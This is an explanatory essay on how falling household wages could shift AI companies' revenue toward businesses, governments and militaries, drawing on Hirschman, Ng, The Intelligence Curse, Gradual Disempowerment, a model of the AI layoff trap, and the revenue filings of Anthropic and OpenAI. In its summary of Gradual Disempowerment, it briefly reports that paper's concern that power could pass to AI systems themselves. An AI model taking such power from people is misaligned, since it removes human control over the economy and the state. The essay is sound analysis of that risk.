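# Whose demand AI companies serve if household wages shrink

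## Why it matters who pays an AI company

AI companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell chatbot subscriptions to individuals. They also sell the use of their models to businesses, which build them into their own software and offices, and to governments and armed forces. Most households rely on wages to pay for what they buy. Several writers have argued that if AI takes over much of the work people are now paid to do, households will matter less as customers. AI companies would then earn their money from other customers, and the public would lose some of its influence over how AI behaves.

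Suppose five million people each pay an AI company $20 a month for a chatbot, which brings in $1.2 billion a year. Losing one subscriber would barely affect revenue. But if the company made the chatbot steer people toward advertisers' products and one subscriber in ten canceled, it would lose $120 million a year, and its managers would have to explain the loss. If the company instead sold the same model to ten large institutions, including banks, insurers, ministries and an army, for $120 million a year each, its revenue would be the same. Losing one ministry would then cut revenue as much as losing half a million subscribers would have. The people whose loan applications and benefit claims the model processes couldn't put pressure on the company in the same way, because they would have no subscription to cancel.

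### Leaving, complaining and paying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways of influencing an organization. Exit means leaving, as when a customer stops buying or a member resigns. Voice means complaining to the people in charge to get them to change something. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave. But if the most demanding customers leave first, the organization loses the people who complain the loudest.

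Hirschman's example was Nigeria's state railway, which served its customers badly even though trucks competed with it. Losing customers did not frighten the managers, because the public treasury covered the losses. Complaints did not move them either, because the shippers who cared most had already switched to trucks. A supplier can let its customers go if someone else will pay it, and the worry is that AI companies will become suppliers of that kind.

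Market leverage is the power to change what a company does because refusing would lose it money or staff it needs. Subscribers have this leverage because they can cancel, and employees have it as long as they are hard to replace. Political influence is separate, since a law binds an AI company whether or not the people who voted for it have ever been customers.

The labor share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) compares the economy to one giant paycheck, with some going to workers as wages and benefits and the rest going to profits, dividends, rents and interest. Household demand is what households spend on goods and services, whether the money comes from wages, savings, investments or public payments. The labor share can therefore fall without household demand falling.

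Much of businesses' demand is derived demand, meaning that it depends on what their own customers buy. A supermarket chain pays for AI in order to sell groceries, so if shoppers spend less, the chain needs less AI. An AI company that swaps subscribers for business clients may therefore still depend indirectly on households. But households have less influence over the company, because shoppers will leave a supermarket over the price of milk but hardly ever over which AI model plans its deliveries. An army's demand for AI depends on taxes, borrowing and the state's goals rather than on consumer sales.

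### The argument and its authors

Applied to AI companies, the argument makes five claims:

1. AI lowers the income people earn from work.
2. Household spending falls with it.
3. AI companies come to earn more of their revenue from other payers: businesses, governments, militaries and capital owners (people and funds whose income comes mainly from shares, property and other assets).
4. Companies build for whoever pays them.
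5. The public loses influence over how AI behaves.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng made an early version of this argument in the letter *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, which starts from the finding that countries rich in oil or other resources can become less democratic than similar countries without them. A ruler can hire foreign contractors to pump the oil, pay security forces with the proceeds, and have little reason to educate or protect the population. Ng feared that AI could put many more people in that population's position. Ng also answered the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had argued that AI builders would spread their product widely for the same reason Tesla wants to sell cars to as many people as possible. Ng replied that Tesla sells cars only to people who earn enough to afford one.

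The reply works better for cars than for chatbots, because serving one more user costs a software company far less than building one more car costs Tesla, and a company can give a basic version away. People without wages might therefore keep their access to AI, but they would have no payment to withhold, and their leverage over the company depends more on paying than on having access.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that states, corporations and other powerful actors look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring them a return, usually as taxes or profits, and people affect their ability to stay in power, whether by voting or by threatening revolt. Their corporate example is the free meals and laundry that Silicon Valley firms offer, which may keep an engineer from joining a competitor. Once AI can do the engineer's work more cheaply, the firm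 loses that reason to offer them. Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" to mean that actors who have AI that can replace human labor lose their incentive to invest in people, much as governments that live on oil money have little incentive to invest in a population they do not need to tax.

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine also describe AI companies collecting income from the whole economy by selling AI to firms and states that use it to replace their workers. Firms that sell to the public would last for a while, then fade as their customers lose their earnings. This raises the question of whom the economy would produce for. Drago and Laine answer that states want territory, companies want to enrich their owners, and very rich people may want to colonize Mars or just enjoy themselves. In the limit, they write, much of the economy could run in loops without human consumers.

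This argument is coherent as economics, since demand requires a buyer with money but the buyer need not have earned it as wages. The difficulty is the transition from today's economy to that limiting case. Drago and Laine grant that companies might rely on people as consumers "for a short time", and much depends on how long that is. During that time, household budgets still affect how much AI companies' business clients buy, because those clients' demand for AI is derived from demand for their own products.

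*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), raised a similar concern three months before Drago and Laine, through a different argument. It describes a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace people in one role after another. This can happen without anyone planning it, whereas most writing about catastrophic risk from AI imagines a sudden event, such as an AI system seizing control.

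Kulveit and colleagues' central distinction is between deliberate and unplanned influence. People exert deliberate influence when they vote, strike, boycott companies or buy products that match their values. They also have influence they never planned, because the economy and the state cannot run without them. A person in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all find it worth supplying to someone with money, and the buyer has money mainly because someone needs the buyer's work. Nobody in this chain set out to exert influence. Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned kind matters more, and that people underrate it because they have never lived without it.

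AI would weaken both strikes and boycotts. A strike loses force if software can do the strikers' jobs, and a boycott does when the boycotters have little to spend. Losses of influence in one area also make losses in another more likely, since companies that grow richer by automating can use the money to shape policy and public opinion in favor of more automation. Kulveit and colleagues believe the process could become irreversible and even end in human extinction. The five claims do not depend on that much stronger conclusion.

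The versions differ on who gains. Ng worries about rulers and a small group with access to AI. Drago and Laine expect the powerful actors to remain under human control, at least for a while. Kulveit and colleagues take seriously the possibility that power passes to the AI systems themselves, which would direct a growing share of spending. The versions also differ on how much votes would protect people. Drago and Laine see people's political power as a second reason to look after them, which can outlast the economic one, and they regard democracy as a likely precondition for escaping the curse. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic because they think governments answer to citizens partly out of need for their taxes, labor and military service.

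*Gradual Disempowerment* also distinguishes between relative disempowerment, in which people stay as rich as before or get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment is enough to change a company's priorities. If the five million subscribers keep paying their $1.2 billion while institutions come to pay $12 billion, households will supply only 9% of the revenue, even though they spend as much as before.

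### Two American baselines

Kulveit and colleagues cite two US figures to show how much the economy depends on people. Consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70% of GDP (gross domestic product, the value of what a country produces in a year), and the share of GDP that pays for labor has stayed around 60% for over a century.

The spending figure holds up. The federal statistics agency that measures GDP put the share at 67.8% for early 2024, in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product* (2024). For the third quarter of 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026) lists consumer spending at a yearly rate of $22.3 trillion. EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) gives corporate earnings of $4.42 trillion, which implies a GDP of about $33.1 trillion and a consumer share of about 67.5%. (The two figures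 come from different releases, so the decimal deserves little trust.)

The consumer share of GDP has been fairly stable only in peacetime since the Second World War. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' annual *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025) puts it at 81.8% in 1932, during the Depression. It fell from 69.3% in 1940 to under 54% in 1942. Wages did not collapse in those two years, but the government became a much bigger buyer, and a large part of the country's output quickly shifted to meet its demand.

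The labor figure is more out of date. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports the lowest share in a series that begins in 1947. The same measure was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers*. A second official measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell from 53.0% in 2021 to 50.9% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026). It reached 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, while the share going to corporate profits hit a record high, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 is on track to be the only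 year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

The difference between 60% and any of these numbers doesn't measure a fall, because the figures are calculated differently. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses an international database that counts part of what self-employed people earn as labor income. The 49.6% covers only employees, and the 52.8% leaves out farms and government. Still, both official series have fallen, so the paper's phrase "remarkably stable" no longer describes them.

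It is unclear how much of the decline AI has caused. The labor share has been falling for decades, and the news site GDN Online names weaker unions and globalization among the causes. Michael Feroli, a JPMorgan economist quoted by Axios, finds that the return on capital rose to a higher level around the pandemic, before the AI boom. Axios also reports that some researchers think AI is already squeezing pay, but the labor share's record low in 2026 is weak evidence for that because the share was already falling.

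### How the claims come apart

Wages can rise even as labor's share of income falls. GDP grew 6% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, not adjusted for inflation, according to EconoTimes. If workers' share of income slips from 50.9% to 49.6% while income grows by 6%, total pay still rises by about 3%. Consumer spending, also unadjusted, rose by about 6% over the same year, even as the labor share hit a record low. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) lists consumer spending among the sources of real growth in that quarter.

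None of this shows wages are safe. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model in which wages grow during the first part of automation and collapse before machines can do everything. If that is right, wage growth in the early years would be little help in predicting later wages. Drago and Laine quote a guess by the researcher Matthew Barnett that wages have roughly a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence level before 2045.

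The later claims also don't necessarily follow from one another. Households short of money might give up restaurant meals but keep paying for a chatbot, particularly if it helps them look for work. Business clients might cut their own AI budgets as their sales fall, and then the AI company's revenue would shrink instead of moving to other payers. A company that earns nearly everything from institutions might still treat the public well because the law requires it, because its staff insist, or because a hospital does not want a model that lies to patients. And people who had lost all their influence as customers could still vote.

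If each of the five claims had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would be true about a third of the time. But the conclusion does not require all five. Businesses and governments can outspend households on AI even while wages are high and rising, as the US government outspent households on steel in 1942. The public's leverage would then shrink without anyone losing a job.

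## From lower wages to lower household spending, and who could spend instead

AI may well have made it harder for some young Americans to get a first job. But the evidence that it has lowered pay more widely is weak, and US household spending was still growing in the third quarter of 2026. The argument that AI will shrink household spending therefore relies mostly on economic models of what would happen if automation went much further.

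### Jobs and pay so far

The best-known evidence concerns workers aged 22 to 25. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) tracked them through September 2025 using monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after accounting for other changes at each firm. This relative fall could occur without layoffs if employment stayed flat in exposed occupations while growing in others. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were mainly in occupations where AI does a task outright rather than helping a person do it, and employers adjusted the number of jobs more than pay.

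Meng and Chen (2026) report in *How Much Labour Displacement* that an August 2026 revision of the study raises the estimated gap to 19%, and they give reasons not to blame all of it on AI. The gap shrinks after adjusting for education, and part of it opened before generative AI arrived. Similar gaps opened during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. A separate study by Tucker finds a 12.4% decline for ages 22 to 24 and attributes up to a quarter of that to monetary policy. In Denmark, the decline in early-career jobs was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged their staff to use AI.

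*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews this literature and calls the evidence mixed. One study it covers, by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, finds that firms adopting AI employ fewer juniors relative to seniors mainly because they hire fewer juniors, not because more juniors leave. That would hurt people who can't get junior jobs, but it reduces total household spending only slightly at first, since new hires are few and earn less than seniors.

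Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, tested whether AI had hurt recent graduates' employment in June, July and August 2026, when they thought AI use at work might be widespread enough for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young workers without degrees. Including people who had stopped looking but still wanted a job made the graduates' rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

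Failing to find a clear effect doesn't show that there is none, and Meng and Chen tried to measure how large an effect could have gone undetected. From late 2024 to mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their work hours using generative AI, and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. If employers had turned every saved hour into lower employment, each 1% of work time spent with AI would have reduced employment by about 0.36%. When Meng and Chen re-estimated one prominent study that had found no decline, the data were consistent with a reduction of up to 0.39%, so the study can't rule out even that extreme case. Their calculation needs several strong assumptions, and they made some of the choices in it after seeing the results. But even the extreme case comes to only about 2% of work hours, because people still used AI for so little of their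 work.

The largest estimated pay cut comes from *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026), which compares parts of the city with more and less exposure to AI. It finds that wages in 2023 were about 17.5% lower where exposure was one standard deviation higher. The study checks in several ways whether other shocks could explain this. But 2023 was very early for generative AI to have changed how most employers worked, so such a large effect in one city needs confirmation elsewhere. The estimate also fits poorly with the American payroll records, in which pay barely adjusted.

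Most of the long fall in the labor share came before AI. The official series that Axios charts was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% after 2010. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the surprising recent gains in US productivity also predate AI.

### The layoff trap

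Some companies have gone much further than the averages suggest. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 employees, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) use this case to ask why companies would go ahead with mass layoffs if every company can see that workers are also customers and that the layoffs will shrink its market.

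Their answer is that a firm keeps all the money it saves by replacing a worker, while its rivals bear most of the lost sales. The model has N identical firms selling to the same market. Each firm chooses α, the share of its tasks to hand to AI, and each automated task costs one worker's job. The other quantities are:

- w, the wage for a task, and c, the cost of having AI do it, so that the saving is s = w − c
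- k, which measures how quickly tasks become harder to automate as a firm works through the easy ones
- λ, the fraction of their income that workers spend on this market's goods
- η, the fraction of a displaced worker's wage that new work or public support replaces

A displaced worker loses (1 − η)w of income and would have spent a fraction λ of it in this market. Each automated task therefore reduces sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. The firms share sales equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only ℓ/N.

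Now consider a firm deciding whether to automate a little more. It gains s, pays an extra integration cost of kα, and loses ℓ/N in sales. It keeps going until s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, so it chooses

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

If all the firms chose one rate together to maximize their joint profit, they would count the whole loss ℓ and stop at

α = (s − ℓ)/k.

(Both rates must lie between 0 and 1, so a formula result of 1.2 means full automation.) The difference between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which grows with the number of competitors. A monopolist bears the entire loss of sales, so it has no reason to overshoot.

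Each firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. A firm that doesn't lay people off still loses sales when the others do, and it misses out on the savings from layoffs. Foreseeing the lost sales therefore doesn't help, and neither does a promise of restraint that nobody can enforce.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example with a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.3, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.3. The saving s is then 0.7 and the lost sales ℓ are 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. With k = 1 and very many firms, each firm automates 70% of its tasks, although 35% would maximize their joint profit. If every firm automates a share α of its tasks, profit per original job changes by (s − ℓ)α − kα²/2 compared with no automation. This is a gain of about 0.061 at 35% and zero at 70%, so the firms lay off most of their staff without increasing their profit.

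Suppose the firms pay c to an outside AI vendor. The paper treats c only as a cost and does not count whoever receives it among the winners or losers. When automation rises from 35% to 70%, the vendor's income per original job doubles from 0.105 to 0.21, while the wages the firms pay fall from 0.65 to 0.30. The table applies the same formulas to markets of different sizes. Every amount is per original job, and workers' income includes any lost wages that new jobs or public support replace.

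| Competing firms | Tasks automated | Workers' income | Firms' profit gain | AI vendor's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.755 | 0.061 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.633 | 0.046 | 0.158 |
| 7 | 65% | 0.545 | 0.016 | 0.195 |
| Very many | 70% | 0.510 | 0 | 0.210 |

In this example, the vendor earns the most in the markets where its clients and their workers do worst. But its gain depends on its price, c. If competition among AI companies pushed c down to 0.1, firms in a crowded market would automate 90% of tasks and the vendor would collect 0.09 per job, less than half as much as before. Workers would lose more, and most of what AI companies had been earning would go to their clients.

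Very cheap AI also changes who is in the trap. If automation had no integration costs, firms would hurt themselves only when s is smaller than ℓ, that is, when AI saves less per task than the displaced worker would have spent. As c approaches zero, s approaches the full wage, which ℓ cannot exceed. The owners then gain from automating everything, and only the workers lose. So the paper's striking claim that over-automation harms both sides applies best when AI is only moderately cheaper than people, or when the last tasks are expensive to automate. (Higher output per task makes things worse in the paper's extended model, since each firm also tries to take market share from rivals who are doing the same thing.)

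Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs as a test, because that combination would be hard to explain with ordinary models of cost-cutting technology. US data do not show this pattern. Corporate profits rose at a yearly rate of $384 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and another $206 billion in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement has not reached the necessary scale, and they describe their contribution as identifying a vulnerability rather than diagnosing a crisis.

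### Six remedies

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge six policies by whether they bring automation back to the rate that maximizes the firms' joint profit. With seven firms, where the differences between the policies are easiest to see, that rate is 35% of tasks, but the firms automate 65%.

A universal basic income, meaning an equal payment to everyone with or without a job, leaves the 65% unchanged because it adds the same amount to a firm's sales however many workers the firm replaces. A tax on profits also leaves it unchanged, for a similar reason. If the government takes a fifth of profit at every rate of automation, the same rate is still the most profitable.

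Retraining helps by raising η. If displaced workers recovered 60% of their lost wages instead of 30%, ℓ would drop to 0.2 and the best joint rate would rise to 50%. The firms would automate slightly more than before, at 67%, but the excess over the best joint rate would shrink from 30 percentage points to 17. If workers recovered all their lost wages, the excess would disappear. If they moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too slowly, because each firm would receive only part of the extra sales it created.

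Giving workers a share of profits helps a little, but even if they received all of the profit, the seven firms would cut automation only from 65% to 61%. No firm would share its profits voluntarily, because it would get back only about 7 cents in sales for each dollar it gave its workers.

Bargaining among firms works better in theory. Four of the seven could agree to take into account the damage they do to one another, and would then automate 50%, but the other three would stay at 65%. Getting all seven to agree is harder, since each gains by cheating and none can easily check what the others have automated. Workers can't solve the problem by bargaining either, because much of the harm from a firm's layoffs falls on other firms' owners.

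Only a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that rivals lose, ℓ(1 − 1/N), would close the gap completely. With seven firms, the tax is 0.30 per task, or over 40% of the saving. The government would have to measure automation inside firms, perhaps through payroll and purchasing records, and firms might move the work abroad. The tax would nearly halve the AI vendor's income in the example, from 0.195 to 0.105, so AI companies would have a reason to oppose it.

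A policy can protect household spending without reducing excess automation. In the model, a basic income has no effect on excess automation, but it does give people money to spend. The paper also warns against treating its result as a judgment on every kind of basic income.

### Where the saved wages go

In the basic model, firm owners spend none of their income in the market. This assumption matters most for whether AI reduces total spending or just changes who spends. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax it by letting owners spend some fraction of their profits in the market.

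Without integration costs, owners' spending can replace the spending lost from workers. In the worked example, full automation would take 0.35 of workers' spending out of the market for each job. If owners spent half their profits there, as workers do with their wages, their extra spending would exactly offset that loss and keep sales steady.

With integration costs and very many firms, owners' spending doesn't help, because automation leaves them no extra profit. The firms save 0.70 in wages per original job. Of that, 0.21 goes to the AI vendor, 0.245 goes to integration, and 0.245 is lost through lower sales. With fewer firms, owners keep some profit, and their spending narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If owners spent half their profits in the market, the seven firms would automate 61% of tasks rather than 65%.

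But the 0.21 and the 0.245 stay in the economy. The vendor pays for chips, electricity, engineers and buildings, and passes some of the money to shareholders. Consultants and software firms presumably collect much of the integration cost. All of these people can buy things. A model of one market leaves out whatever they buy in other markets. The paper argues that adding more markets would make matters worse, since laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. They do, but the people who receive the saved wages also spend everywhere, and the paper does not establish which effect is larger.

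### Whether investment can replace shoppers

National accounts divide GDP by who buys the output:

GDP = consumer spending + investment + government purchases + exports − imports.

Investment here means new buildings, equipment, software and additions to stocks of goods, not purchases of shares. The equation holds by definition, so it can't show that others will spend more when households spend less. GDP can fall instead. If US consumer spending dropped by a tenth, keeping GDP from falling would require other buyers to spend another $2.2 trillion a year, about half of all US corporate earnings.

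Other buyers were already increasing their spending quickly. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis attributes most of the pickup to investment and government spending. Consumer spending was also rising, so these figures don't show whether investment would hold up if households cut back. Investment usually falls in ordinary recessions because companies put off expansion when they expect fewer customers.

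Economists argued about this over a century ago. In *Theoretical Foundations of Marxism* (1905), Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky imagined an economy in which machines had replaced all but one worker. That worker would run all the machines, which would produce more machines and goods for the capitalists' own use. He thought capital could keep growing even if the working class disappeared, as long as each industry produced what the others needed.

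Business investment can replace lost household spending, at least for a while. Say an economy produces 100 units, of which people consume 70 and companies invest 30. If consumption falls to 40 and investment rises to 60, the economy still sells everything it makes. But the new machines add capacity. If they raise output to 120 and people still consume 40, investment must reach 80, and its share of output must keep rising every year after that.

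Underconsumptionists, who hold that an economy breaks down when ordinary people can't afford what it produces, thought this absurd. Rosa Luxemburg objected in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913) that capitalists would have no reason to keep expanding production for its own sake. A company orders a machine because it expects to sell what the machine makes, so the chain of orders has to end with somebody who wants the final product. Once companies doubt that this buyer exists, they cancel their orders and the economy slumps.

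Luxemburg was describing derived demand, and most companies today behave this way. Her objection is less convincing as a claim about what is possible, because the final buyer doesn't have to be a wage earner. Drago and Laine's production loops are close to Tugan-Baranovsky's economy. For example, a mine might sell metal to a robot factory that sells robots back to the mine. Such a loop only has a point if someone wants something from it, but that could be an owner who wants a larger fortune or a government that wants a larger army. Either can keep paying for the loop without selling anything to the public.

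Real economies have gone some way in this direction, as the United States did during the Second World War. In China, household consumption has been around 40% of GDP or lower for most of this century, with investment about as large, and the economy grew very fast. But China also had exports to sell and rapidly rising wages, so its growth doesn't show what happens when wages collapse. Both cases show that consumer spending can be a far smaller share of the economy than it is in America now, but neither economy ran without mass consumers.

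In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that capital owners could end up with nearly all income. In the past, investing in more machines made workers relatively scarce, which raised wages and held down the return on further machines. If robots and AI can fully replace people, extra capital no longer needs extra workers, so its return is no longer held down in this way. People who start with more wealth and save more of it would then grow richer relative to everyone else unless governments taxed them.

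Whether household demand falls when wages shrink depends on who owns the capital. Millions of pension savers would spend their dividends on groceries and rent, much as they spend wages. If a few thousand families own nearly everything, they could still keep total spending high, but more of it would go to investment and to projects that interest them.

### How much the rich already buy

Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm, estimated in early 2025 that the top tenth of US earners, households making about $250,000 a year or more, did about half of all consumer spending, up from about 36% three decades earlier. Moody's infers these figures from Federal Reserve data on household finances. The top tenth's share is much smaller in the federal survey that asks people what they buy, though surveys tend to miss some of what rich people spend. The true share is uncertain, and it greatly affects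 how easily spending by the rich could replace spending by everyone else.

Suppose the other nine-tenths of households cut their spending by 20%. If the top tenth does half of all spending, it would have to spend 20% more to keep total spending unchanged. If it does only a quarter, it would have to spend 60% more. A big rise in share prices might produce a 20% increase, but a 60% increase is much harder to imagine, because rich households tend to save a large part of any extra income.

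Many households with incomes above $250,000 reach that level because someone works as a lawyer, doctor or software engineer, not because they own capital. If AI replaced well-paid professionals, it would reduce spending by the group that is supposed to make up for everyone else. People who live mainly on dividends and property income are a much smaller group.

Rich households also buy different things. A family with a hundred times the average income may pay for the most expensive version of a chatbot, but it won't buy a hundred subscriptions. A company that sells to millions of people would lose customers even if total consumer spending stayed the same, and the customers it kept would have unusual needs.

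### Why wages might hold up

The argument so far assumes that AI pushes wages down, but there are serious reasons to doubt that it will, or at least to expect it to take a long time.

Prices should fall as AI makes things cheaper to produce. Prices also fall in the basic model of *The AI Layoff Trap*, where firms make the same quantity of goods however much they automate, and the price drops until buyers take all of it. "Lost sales" therefore means lower prices, not unsold goods, and someone who keeps a job at the old wage can buy more. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let AI raise output, they acknowledge that counting only money understates what people gain from cheaper goods. But lower prices are little help to someone with no income, and AI won't do much to make land in a crowded city cheaper.

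New kinds of work may also appear. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have shown how past automation took over old tasks while new tasks in which people had the advantage restored demand for labor. Building data centers and power plants is a current example, and some of those jobs pay more than the ones AI replaces. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that new work could reverse their result but doubt that it will. They cite research finding that displaced workers suffer large and lasting earnings losses, and that new work has not always kept pace with displacement over the past four decades.

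Falling wages can slow automation by themselves, because replacing cheaper workers saves less money. But in the model, the incentive to automate too much disappears only when wages fall close to the cost of AI, and by then the people who kept their jobs have little to spend.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), describe a race between automation and the building of new capital. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can.) Automation crowds people into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. More machines and computing power make those tasks more valuable, which raises wages. If enough tasks always remain too complex to automate, wages can keep rising forever. If human abilities have a limit and AI passes it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation outpaces investment. Heavy investment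 in AI could therefore hold wages up during the transition, even though it looks like a bad sign for workers.

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Restrepo considers an economy that has already reached AGI. Each person's wage settles at the value of the computing power needed to do their work. Wages need not fall below today's level, but they stop rising with the economy. Output keeps growing as people build more computers, so labor's share of income approaches zero even if no worker takes a pay cut.

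Households could keep spending as much as they do now, and cheaper goods could even make them better off, while other buyers' spending grew much faster. This would be relative disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues' sense. If household spending stayed at $22 trillion while the economy grew to ten times its present size, households' share of the economy would fall from about two-thirds to less than 7%, and companies seeking growth would mostly turn to other buyers.

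## Who pays AI companies in 2026

AI companies have already begun to turn to buyers other than households, although household spending is still growing. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses, and OpenAI began to get more revenue from businesses than from consumers in the summer of 2026. Google and Meta, which also build large AI models, get most of their revenue from advertisers.

A company's revenue mix is the share of its income that comes from each kind of customer. Outsiders often have to infer it for AI companies, which tend to report how customers pay or how much they spend rather than whether they are households, banks or ministries.

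Many of the figures in the news are also run rates. A run rate is revenue from a recent period, often one month, scaled up to a full year. Sacra, a market research firm, estimates in its company profile *Anthropic* that Anthropic's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October 2026, which would mean about $6.7 billion a month. Anthropic's actual revenue over the twelve months to September was about $35 billion. The run rate is more than twice as high because the company was growing so fast.

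### Anthropic's large customers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts as it prepared to sell shares to the public. It filed its first prospectus on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results a week later in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Revenue that quarter was $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

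According to Sacra's account of the amended filing, 79% of this came from usage fees and 21% from subscriptions. Usage fees depend on how much text a model reads and writes, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Claude Opus 5.5, for example, costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. A company that has Claude check its software all night pays for every token, while a subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, with a limit on use.

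The 79% is usage revenue and the 21% is subscription revenue, so the split doesn't separate businesses from consumers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) comes close to treating it as if it did, by contrasting enterprise customers who pay for usage with individual subscriptions. A freelance programmer who pays by the token adds to usage revenue. Anthropic also sells businesses a Team plan at $20 a month per person with annual billing, so a law firm that buys it for 100 lawyers adds $24,000 a year to subscription revenue. Because subscription revenue includes business purchases like this one, households' share could be well below 21%.

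Customer size gives a better limit on households' share of revenue. Over the twelve months to September, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000, and together they supplied $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26%. The large customers include some "prosumers", individuals who buy professional products (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). But very few people can spend $100,000 a year on AI, so households can't directly supply much more than 26%. They probably supply less, because the smaller customers must include many small firms.

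The average large customer paid Anthropic about $2.2 million over the year. The average small customer paid about $230, close to the $240 price of a year of Claude Pro at $20 a month. One large customer therefore brought in about as much revenue as 9,500 small ones.

Anthropic's revenue is also unevenly spread among its large customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) lists more than 1,900 customers spending more than $1 million and about 250 spending more than $10 million. The five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of $1.7 billion each. Some of these five may resell Claude or build it into their own products, in which case they could represent a great many users.

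This concentration has been falling. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), citing a leaked draft of the prospectus, reports that two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer supplied more than 10%, and by the third quarter the share from the five largest had fallen to about 21%. But losing one of them would still hurt, and Kahn notes that many contracts let customers cut their use or quit with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract, which is about two months of revenue at October's pace.

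### OpenAI's shift toward business

In October 2024, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told Bloomberg that about 75% of the company's revenue came from consumers who paid for ChatGPT. By the start of 2026, consumers accounted for 60% of revenue and businesses for 40%. On August 14, Friar told shareholders that business revenue had overtaken consumer revenue, months ahead of plan, according to TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*.

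The Information (2026) put OpenAI's run rate at $25 billion in February. If consumers still accounted for 60% of revenue and businesses for 40%, consumers were paying at a rate of $15 billion a year and businesses at $10 billion. By mid-August the run rate was $40 billion, split about equally, so each group was paying around $20 billion a year. By this rough calculation, consumer revenue grew by a third in six months while business revenue doubled.

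OpenAI's total revenue rose 20% in July and its business revenue rose 32%, according to TNW. If businesses made up half of revenue by the end of the month, consumer revenue must have grown by about 10%. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026) instead gives 20% as the growth in consumer revenue alone. 杨, in *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*, agrees with TNW that the 20% covers the whole company, and adds Friar's remark that the consumer business was also growing at a good pace. On either reading, consumers paid OpenAI more in July than in June.

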